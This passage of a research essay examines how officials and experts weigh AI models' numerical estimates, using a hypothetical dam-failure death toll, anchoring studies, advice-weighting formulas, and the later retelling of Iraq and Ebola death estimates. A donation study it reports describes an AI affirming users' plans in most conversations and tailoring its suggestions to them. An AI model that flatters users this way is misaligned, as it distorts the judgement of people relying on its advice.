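| Average error without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
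| Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average, so the weight of 0.44 they gave its figures is not in itself evidence of bias. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could apparently tell good figures from bad ones to some extent, but the bad ones still influenced them.

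These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group looked at the images a second time without the AI. A fresh look and a fairly accurate AI both tend to produce estimates near the truth, so the experts' second estimates would have somewhat resembled the AI's figures even if the experts had ignored the AI.

The experts gave the AI more weight when they were rushed, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring. But the experts' own estimates were worse under time pressure, so relying more on the AI may have been reasonable. Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. In a study of AI-assisted predictions of students' performance, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, less time made it harder for people to move away from the AI's figure, but a study of consumers' price judgements found no such effect.

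The clearest harm occurred around the threshold for one kind of genetic test, which requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows that an AI can reduce the average error without improving decisions. When experts switched wrongly, their estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without a time limit and 28 with one.

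More experienced experts relied on the AI less. An official who has never dealt with a dam failure would probably rely on the model's figure more than these pathologists did, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The pathologists' task was also much easier to check, since the cells were on the screen and the answer had to be between 0% and 100%.

### When the user's figure anchors the model

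A number the user mentions can also influence the model's estimate. An official might write, "I've heard it could be about 500. How many people would die if the dam failed?" The model should take the 500 into account if it came from an engineer's study, but give it little weight if it came from a rumour.

Suppose the model's estimate would have been 3,000 without the remark, but the mention of 500 moves it 39% of the way towards 500 on a log scale, to about 1,500. An official who starts at 500 and moves halfway to the model's estimate, also on a log scale, ends at about 870, instead of the 1,200 or so they would have reached had the estimate stayed at 3,000. The official may also take the model's lower figure as independent support for the rumour.

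Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions began with a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Others followed an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." The researchers counted a question as anchored if the shift in the model's answers was statistically significant and large. The share of anchored questions ranged from 61% for a very small model to 22% for Qwen3-235B, which reasons before it answers. Comparisons had more effect than irrelevant statements, anchoring GPT-4o on 37% of questions compared with 13%.

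The researchers then tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions on which each model was still anchored:

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Tell the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Give it relevant background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to improve its first answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Train it on its own unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
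| Have it set a standard for its reasoning, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Telling the model to think carefully made anchoring slightly worse, and setting a standard first helped only one of the two models. Simple instructions may not reduce anchoring in stronger models either. Lou and Sun (2026) found that it persisted in more capable GPT models even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

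An anchor may move a model's whole range, not just its best guess. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured the probabilities that six small, old models gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. A higher anchor usually shifted the distribution upwards.

No single anchoring index for models deserves much confidence, because the result depends heavily on how the test is designed. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying the model, the prompt, the question, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt introduced the anchor, and how the analysis treated outliers. The index ranged from below 0, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked reasonable-looking versions that showed strong anchoring or none.

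#### Asking for several estimates

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) tested whether asking a model for several estimates instead of one reduces anchoring. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt described them either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. Models gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. Jhang measured anchoring with the log-scale index.

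For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the index for random anchors fell from 0.95 with one estimate to 0.34 with five. This means that answers after the high anchor were about 2.2 times as high as answers after the low anchor with one estimate, but only 1.3 times as high with five. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These are sample averages, not confirmed effects, but they don't support asking every model for several estimates. Asking for several estimates clearly made gpt-oss-120b worse at a different task, in which the prompt stated that something had happened and the model judged how likely it had been. The model's error grew by about 11 percentage points.

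Random anchors had little effect on the single estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the questions had known answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of them that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for those two models. A model can ignore a misleading number when it already knows the answer, so this result may not hold for quantities that no model knows, such as how many people a dam failure would kill.

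In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue mathematically that any model that processes text in order must be influenced to some degree by an earlier number. Even if they are right, the influence could be too small to matter, as it seems to be for some newer models on factual questions.

The safest remedy is for the official to ask about the dam in a new conversation without mentioning 500, note the answer, and only then supply the figure and its source. If the model's estimate changes, the official can ask what information the figure added, since a rumoured 500 should change the estimate very little.

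### Protecting the official's judgement

Among remedies for anchoring in people, considering the opposite has the most direct experimental support. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after suggesting a high or a low price. The suggested price still influenced experts who first had to give reasons against it, but it influenced them less. Selective recall predicts this result, because giving reasons against the price brings to mind facts that people would otherwise overlook. For the dam, the official could write down why the toll might be far below 3,000 (a daytime failure with hours of warning) and why it might be far above (a failure at night that blocks the only road out). The official should do both, because nobody knows whether the model's estimate is too high or too low.

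Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's has more mixed effects. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so the procedure protects against bad advice but also leads people to reject some good advice. The pathologists in Rosbach's study had also made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and the AI's figure still influenced them.

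For an experienced engineer, writing down a first estimate is probably worth the trouble, and it gives colleagues a record of what the engineer thought before seeing the model's answer. For an official who knows nothing about floods, a first estimate would be little better than a random number, and it could itself become an anchor. That official could instead record the decision threshold: "We will pay for the agreement if there is at least a one-in-five chance of more than 10,000 deaths." The model's figure can't influence a threshold that was set beforehand. This advice follows from the theory of anchoring but has not been tested directly.

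Giving the range before the median has the weakest support. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which 289 people read background information and then estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile. Their estimates covered about 51% of the distance from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came before the background, and 68% when it came after. The paper's stated effect size doesn't match its test result, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The experiment also tested only when to show a number, not whether to show a range before a point estimate.

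The first number an official sees can shift their later judgement, so an AI model estimating a flood's death toll should probably explain what drives the toll, such as the warning time and the number of people in the flood's path, before giving any figure. It can then give the range and median in one sentence, such as "between 300 and 30,000 deaths, with a middle estimate of 3,000", so that the official doesn't settle on one number before seeing the others.

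## How much weight people give to figures from an AI

An official who already has a figure in mind must decide how far to move when an AI model gives a different one. Psychologists call the size of the move the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the adviser's that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

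Someone who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, and someone who adopts the adviser's figure gives it a weight of 1. The right weight depends on how accurate the adviser's estimate is compared with the person's own.

### The ideal weight

Suppose the official guesses that a dam failure would kill 100 people, and this guess could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way (σ = 2.8). The model then gives its median of 3,000, uncertain by a factor of ten either way (σ = 1.4). If the official puts a weight of w on the model's figure, on a log scale, the expected squared error of the result is

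(1 − w)² × σ(own)² + w² × σ(adviser)²

This assumes that neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, and that the two errors are independent. Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest when (1 − w) × σ(own)² equals w × σ(adviser)², so

ideal weight = σ(own)² / (σ(own)² + σ(adviser)²)

This is the same rule as the correction for optimistic estimates, with the official's guess in place of the prior. For the official, it gives 7.84 / (7.84 + 1.96) = 0.8. Moving four-fifths of the way from 100 to 3,000 on a log scale gives a combined estimate of about 1,500 deaths, uncertain by a factor of about 8 either way. Going halfway would leave an uncertainty factor of 13, which is worse than adopting the model's figure.

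| Uncertainty of the official's guess of 100 | Uncertainty of the model's 3,000 | Ideal weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 10 | 0.8 | 1,500 |
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 19 | 0.7 | 1,100 |
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 100 | 0.5 | 550 |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 10 | 0.5 | 550 |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | 0.2 | 200 |

The formula needs the model's actual accuracy, which may be worse than its stated range implies. The second row applies if the model's range of 300 to 30,000 has only a 79% chance of containing the true value, which is the rate for the best model in QuantSightBench. The third row applies if the model's estimate is no more accurate than the official's (σ = 2.8), which lowers the ideal weight to 0.5.

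Believing an overconfident model is better than ignoring it, at least for someone who knows very little. If the official gives the model a weight of 0.8 when 0.5 would be right, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of 45 instead of 26. The official's own estimate, without the model, is uncertain by a factor of 100. This no longer holds if the model is biased, for example if it always underestimates large disasters.

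People can also misjudge their own accuracy. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses the same formula to describe how people combine estimates, but with the accuracy that each person perceives. An official who wrongly believes the guess of 100 is accurate to within a factor of ten will give the model a weight of 0.5 and estimate 550 deaths instead of 1,500.

### The same move on two scales

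Most studies calculate the weight of advice on an ordinary scale, which can distort it just as it distorts the anchoring index. The official's ideal move from 100 to about 1,500 then has a weight of

(1,519 − 100) / (3,000 − 100) = 0.49

A researcher using an ordinary scale would conclude that the official had given the advice only about half weight. Another official who started at 50,000 deaths and also gave the advice a log-scale weight of 0.8 would end at about 5,300, which is a weight of 0.95 on an ordinary scale. The ordinary scale would make the first official look stubborn and the second credulous, even though they treated the advice identically.

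Researchers who study such uncertain quantities could therefore mistake a tendency to guess low for a reluctance to take advice, unless they calculate the weight from the logarithms of the estimates.

### Discounting, aversion and appreciation

In experiments on advice from other people, participants often move only part of the way to the adviser's estimate. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. According to Liu and Sinchaisri, how much people discount advice depends on how much they already know, how expert they think the adviser is, and what is at stake. Moving only part of the way is often correct, so it doesn't show that someone gave the advice too little weight.

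Research on computer advice has produced two findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They reported in 2018 that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation, after participants in their studies preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

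The findings are compatible, because the aversion in the 2015 study arose after people saw errors. An official who asks about a dam that has never failed won't see the model make a mistake about it. The official is therefore more likely to show appreciation than aversion, unless they have seen the model make errors on other subjects.

Both responses can lead to bad decisions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities. They stress that it is a behaviour and not a feeling, since people who are short of time may follow a system they don't trust.

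### Forecasts from two AIs and an expert

Liu and Sinchaisri measured how much 69 people relied on numerical advice in an online game, which they played as part of a university course. The players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After making a first forecast, they saw a recommendation and could revise their answer. The game attributed the recommendation to the city's own AI system, an outside AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all the numbers in advance.

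| Source of the advice | Weight, all rounds pooled | 95% confidence interval | Weight, averaged by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Outside AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

Players relied most on the city's AI according to the pooled measure, but the human expert had the highest average weight when the researchers calculated a weight for each person. The pooled measure gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the player's forecast. If a player moves 2 units towards advice that is 20 away and 160 units towards advice that is 200 away, the separate weights are 0.1 and 0.8. Their average is 0.45, but the pooled weight is 0.79. The pooled results are higher for all three sources, so people probably gave more weight to advice that differed greatly from their own forecast.

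The intervals overlap heavily, and each source appeared in only two rounds, with the same tasks for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether people trust an AI more than an expert. People did use both kinds of advice without simply adopting it, and their average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 in these rounds.

When players saw recommendations from both AIs, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the outside assistant. Many went without a second opinion when getting one took effort. In ten rounds, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the outside assistant's advice. Twenty of the 69 players never saw it, and only three saw it every time.

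An adviser who expects the official to consult another source may be tempted to distort a figure. Suppose an engineer believes that 10,000 people would die but knows that the official's AI model will give an estimate of 3,000. If the official weighs the two figures equally on a log scale, the engineer can bring the official to about 10,000 by saying 33,000. But an official who never consults the model would be left with 33,000. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a version of this tactic and found a slightly lower average error, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Giving an honest range and explaining the disagreement avoids the problem.

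### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Someone with no estimate of their own can still decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes that choice. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

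The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| Repeat with prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% | | |
| Participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
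| Reminders of the stakes before each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the third experiment, with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI slightly less often and answer more accurately, but they still rarely declined to answer.

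The participants' behaviour was more reasonable than it looks from the results. They didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and an AI assistant is often a better source than a vague memory of a film. In the formula, their own σ was very large, so giving the AI's answer a high weight would have been sensible if the AI had been reasonably accurate. They were wrong to assume that it was accurate on this kind of question.

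An official who would otherwise have said "nobody knows how many would die" could make the same mistake if an AI answered "about 3,000". The AI in these experiments gave plain answers, so the experiments don't show whether a wide range would leave the official more doubtful.

### Trust without movement

People can also rate an AI's advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some did not discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

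Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its results are compatible with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

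The AI also gave participants little reason to change their minds. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it apparently adapted its suggestions to the user, much as a figure the user mentions can anchor a model's estimate.

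Donations also depend on values, and people may reasonably think they know their own values better than an adviser does. They have less reason to think they know better than an adviser how many people a flood would kill. The donation study is therefore weak evidence that the official would ignore the model's estimate of 3,000.

#### Experts who adapt the advice

Experts may use a recommendation as a starting point and improve on it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six difficult cases. The doctors chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible choice.

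Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. When the AI's advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these nearby treatments were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away. However, they adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good.

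Two other formats did no better. Doctors who saw several options to consider were right 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid were right 42.9%. Some doctors were frustrated when the AI suggested conflicting treatments with similar confidence. For the dam, this is a reason to give one central estimate with the range instead of a list of possible tolls. But the official would need some knowledge of floods to adapt the estimate as the doctors adapted their treatments.

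### Whether showing the model's confidence helps

A confidence display should help people give more weight to good answers and less to bad ones. Without one, people are poor at telling good answers from bad. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

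The researchers also measured how often a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but people's ratings were higher for it only about 60% of the time. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers couldn't get from the text. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

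Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the model's answers when the wording was more confident. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had no better answer to replace one they doubted. An official who learns that the model's estimate of 3,000 deaths is very uncertain may also have no better estimate, but the range can still change the decision by showing that 20,000 deaths are possible.

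A larger experiment found much weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in most cases with an indication of the chatbot's confidence. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the displays that used percentages showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer affected their trust.

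One reason may be that people interpret the display differently. In interviews for the same research, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Saying "There is a 90% chance that the toll would be between 300 and 30,000" leaves less room for such confusion than putting "confidence: 90%" beside an estimate of 3,000.

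#### More detailed displays

More detail about uncertainty can make people less careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

Uncertainty scores for individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but they made people check less. The share who clicked on a source fell from 56% to 32%, and the share who searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. People's final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

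Splitting the dam estimate into population, escape rate and death rate lets the official inspect each part. This experiment suggests that a neat diagram with an uncertainty score for each part could make the official less likely to inspect them, because the analysis would look as if somebody had already checked it. The AI adviser could instead identify the part that contributes most to the uncertainty and a document or expert that could improve that estimate.

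*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. It also cites work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe a model's record on a dam that hasn't failed, but a developer could display its record on similar estimates, for example "of this model's 90% ranges for past floods, 79% contained the true toll". An official could use that figure to decide how much weight to give the model's estimate.

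### Advice given as a range

Researchers usually judge reliance on AI by whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance this way, 20 of them with novices. This approach works for a diagnosis or a question about a film, but an estimate of 3,000 deaths is neither right nor wrong if the true toll is 5,000. For numerical estimates, the better test is how close the weight a person gives the AI's figure comes to the ideal weight.

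A range should change that weight. Suppose the official hears only "about 3,000" and assumes the figure is accurate to within a factor of two. The ideal weight is then 0.98, and the official would move from 100 deaths to about 2,800. With the full range of 300 to 30,000, the ideal weight is 0.8, and the official should move only to 1,500. If people use ranges properly, they will move less in response to a wide range than to a narrow one with the same median.

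None of these experiments with language models gave people a numerical range, so they can't show whether people make this adjustment. The nearest evidence is Gaertig and Simmons's study of forecasts from statistical models, where adding a narrow range slightly increased how far people moved their estimates toward the forecast. A direct test would give everyone the same median with ranges of different widths, ask for a first and a final estimate, and calculate the weights on a log scale.

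### When many people share one model's error

An AI model can make a group's estimate less accurate even when it improves each member's. Suppose 20 panel members estimate the death toll for the same dam. Their own guesses are each uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, and each member then gives the model's figure the ideal weight of 0.8. The panel averages the members' estimates on a log scale. The table gives the factor by which each result could be wrong either way, at 90% confidence, if the members' errors are independent of the model's.

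| Method | Members' errors are independent | Members' errors correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One member without the model | 100 | 100 |
| One member with the model | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Average of 20 members without the model | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Average of 20 members who each used the model | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Average of 20 members without the model, with the model's figure added once | 2.6 | 5.0 |

If the members' errors are independent, they mostly cancel in the average, but the model's error remains because each member's estimate includes 80% of it. Using the model therefore makes each member's estimate about 13 times more precise but more than doubles the uncertainty of the panel's average.

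The second column is more realistic because human forecasters' errors usually correlate a little. People guessing about a dam failure, for example, may have read the same news reports. At a correlation of 0.2, using the model improves even the panel's average. But in both columns, the best method is to collect the members' own estimates first and then add the model's figure once. The ideal weight for that figure is 0.17 if the members' errors are independent and 0.49 if they correlate at 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a member working alone.

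Because models tend to make similar mistakes, asking a second one adds little. If two models are each uncertain by a factor of ten and their errors are independent, their average is uncertain by a factor of 5.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, as Spiro found, the factor is 8.7. With the correlation of 0.59 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, it is 7.8.

The official's own error may also resemble the model's. If the two errors have a correlation of r, the ideal weight becomes

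(σ(own)² − r × σ(own) × σ(adviser)) / (σ(own)² + σ(adviser)² − 2r × σ(own) × σ(adviser))

With σ = 2.8 for the official and 1.4 for the model, the best weight on the model's estimate rises from 0.8 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 0.5. The official's guess then adds nothing, because the model's estimate already reflects the same information and the same mistakes. If the two estimates matched, that would be weak evidence that both were right.

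There is some evidence that models and people make similar mistakes. Spiro compared the average errors of three models with those of human forecasters in five subject areas, such as economics and health. For questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the two patterns of error were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned human biases from their training data. But a correlation based on only five subject areas is very imprecise, and for later questions it was −0.28.

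Advice from the same model can also make people's choices more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made participants' decisions converge across 30 tasks. Most of the experts surveyed had not expected this, since a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might push them further apart.

Convergence becomes a problem when the model is wrong, because organisations that would normally catch each other's errors may all miss the same one. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this could amplify failures in infrastructure, healthcare and public safety, where many organisations may buy the same system. In the dam example, neighbouring regions that planned with the same overoptimistic model could run short of rescue crews in the same storm, so the official's standing agreement with them would be of little use.

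## What happened to uncertain death estimates when others repeated them

The official who asks about the dam will probably repeat the answer to a minister, who may repeat it to a journalist. Either of them could shorten "a middle estimate of 3,000, with a 90% chance of 300 to 30,000" to "3,000 deaths" or "up to 30,000 deaths". Much the same happened to well-known death estimates for the Iraq war, the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19, and more recently to a claim made by an AI.

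### The Iraq survey of 2004

In September 2004, researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Columbia University and Al-Mustansiriya University in Baghdad surveyed 33 places across Iraq. They chose the places at random, giving areas with more people a higher chance, and interviewed about 30 neighbouring households in each. They asked about births and deaths since January 2002, then compared death rates before and after the March 2003 invasion.

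Interviewing neighbours minimised travel, and therefore danger. But neighbours face similar risks, so 30 households in one street give a less precise national estimate than 30 scattered ones.

One of the places was Falluja, which had seen some of the war's worst violence and accounted for 53 of the 142 deaths recorded after the invasion. The researchers left it out of their main estimate. Elsewhere, the death rate after the invasion was 7.9 per 1,000 people a year, compared with 5.0 before. About 23.7 million people lived in the rest of Iraq, and the period after the invasion lasted 17.8 months, so a rough calculation gives

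(7.9 − 5.0) / 1,000 × 23.7 million × 17.8 / 12 ≈ 102,000 extra deaths

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated 98,000 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 8,000 to 194,000. The *Lancet*, a British medical journal, published the result on 29 October 2004, four days before the US presidential election.

#### The dartboard objection

The same day, Slate columnist Fred Kaplan called the figure meaningless. "This isn't an estimate. It's a dart board," he wrote, comparing it to a poll giving George W. Bush between 4% and 96% of the vote. He preferred the tally by the group Iraq Body Count, which had counted 14,181 to 16,312 civilian deaths in press reports, though he allowed that the toll might be as high as 30,000.

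The main statistical reply is that values near the centre of the interval are much likelier than values at its ends, a point Daniel (2004) made in *Lancet roundup and literature review* on the blog Crooked Timber. On a bell curve with this interval, a toll near 98,000 is about seven times as likely as one near 8,000, and there is a 71% chance of a toll between 50,000 and 150,000. Strictly, a confidence interval describes how often the survey method would capture the truth if researchers repeated it many times, but Daniel argues that reading it as a 95% chance that the true toll lies inside it rarely causes a serious practical mistake.

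Daniel also objected that Kaplan had used only the lower half of the interval. Kaplan's headline was "100,000 Dead—or 8,000", but if the interval's width made 8,000 deaths a serious possibility, it did the same for 194,000.

The comparison with a poll is also weak. A poll is supposed to show who is ahead, and a range of 4% to 96% can't do that. The Iraq interval was entirely above zero, so the survey was precise enough to show the most basic fact, whether more people were dying than before the war, but not whether the toll was above or below 100,000. As with the dam, whether a range is too wide depends on the decision threshold.

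Richard Garfield, one of the researchers, replied further, and Hamre circulated the reply to an email list on Iraq. Garfield wrote that the numbers alone implied a 2.5% chance of fewer than 8,000 deaths and a 10% chance of fewer than about 45,000. (An exact bell curve puts the second figure nearer 37,000.) But the team also knew that violence had gone from causing 2% of deaths to being the leading cause, which made a very low toll less likely. Falluja also suggested that other pockets of intense fighting existed, so Garfield thought the true toll was more likely to be above 98,000 than below it. The argument from violence is stronger than the one from Falluja, which relies on a single extreme place.

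Kaplan had a better objection, which has received less attention. A demographer told him that the pre-war death rate of 5.0 was probably too low, since United Nations data gave 6.8 for the late 1980s. Replacing 5.0 with 6.8 in the calculation above cuts the estimate to about 39,000. However, if families had forgotten or concealed some deaths in both periods, the later rate would also be too low, and the true increase could be larger than the survey found. The confidence interval doesn't show either of these doubts about the quality of the evidence, because it measures only the chance variation from sampling households.

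#### How others repeated the figure

Democracy Now!'s *Iraq Invasion Has Killed 100,000 Civilians* (2004) reported that the study had found "at least 100,000 Iraqi civilians" dead. It omitted the range and, with "at least", presented the middle of the estimate as its minimum. "Civilians" was also wrong, because the survey counted extra deaths from every cause and did not separate civilians from fighters.

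These changes began with the journal and the researchers. According to Daniel, the *Lancet*'s editorial comment referred to "100,000 civilian deaths". The researchers wrote in their summary of "about 100,000 excess deaths, or more", and one of them, Gilbert Burnham, told a newspaper that they were "quite sure" 100,000 was a conservative estimate. The abstract of *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006) gave the earlier result as "nearly 100 000 deaths", without a range.

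Other people kept the range and used it to dismiss the estimate. Guterman (2005), in *Story Ignored When Press Baffled by Statistics*, says American newspapers ignored the study or ran short articles far from the front page, and suggests that unease about the range was a main reason. She called about ten biostatisticians and mortality experts, and none disputed the study's methods or conclusions. The Washington Post had quoted a Human Rights Watch analyst saying the numbers "seem to be inflated", but he told Guterman he hadn't read the paper at the time.

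The range can't be the whole explanation, though, because British journalists had the same range and some of their newspapers put the story on the front page. Guterman also mentions American reluctance to accept the findings and suspicion about the timing. In Britain, Parliament held hearings and the foreign secretary wrote a long response, while the Bush administration said nothing. In December 2005 President Bush put the number of Iraqi deaths at 30,000 "more or less", as the researchers noted in a later reply to Kaplan in Slate. Few people criticized that figure as too uncertain, although "more or less" gave no margin of error.

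Nobody has since established the true number. *Mortality in Iraq associated with the 2003-2011 war and occupation* (2013), a later national survey, still described the earlier estimates as "heterogeneous and controversial".

### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Martin Meltzer and colleagues. They calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if current trends continued. They thought only about two in five cases were being reported, so they multiplied by 2.5 to estimate a total of 1.4 million.

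Both figures were calculated assuming no further intervention and no change in people's behavior, such as how they buried the dead. The same report estimated that the epidemic would end if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were less likely to infect anyone. It added that the higher projections would become very unlikely as aid arrived.

The New York Times headline was "Ebola Cases Could Reach 1.4 Million Within Four Months, C.D.C. Estimates". It kept the time span and the source, but the condition appeared only in the article. Other reports gave "between 550,000 and 1.4 million" cases. These two numbers are the same projection before and after correcting for unreported cases, not the ends of an uncertainty range, and neither allows for error in the growth rate.

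Such an error would have had a large effect on the total. In the corrected projection, cases rose from 21,000 to 1.4 million in the 112 days after 30 September, doubling about every 18 days. If they had doubled every 25 days, the total would have been about 470,000.

By late January, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

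#### Whether the projection was wrong

As a prediction, the projection was too high by a factor of about 29, counting only reported cases. Its defenders can answer that it assumed no further action, and that governments did act. On this view, a warning that helps prevent a disaster has succeeded, and the low final count is not evidence against the projection.

That defence is right in principle but incomplete. The US government had announced a large military mission to Liberia a week before the report came out, so the projection can't have prompted that decision. Part of the projection could also be checked almost immediately. It gave about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September, when the World Health Organization's count was about 6,000. Few of the promised treatment beds had opened by then, so new aid explains little of that gap.

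The condition was also unlikely to hold. The epidemic in Liberia began to shrink before most of the American-built treatment units opened, partly because frightened people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. A projection that assumes nobody will do this for four months is useful for showing the harm inaction could cause, but a poor guide to how many beds a hospital will need in January.

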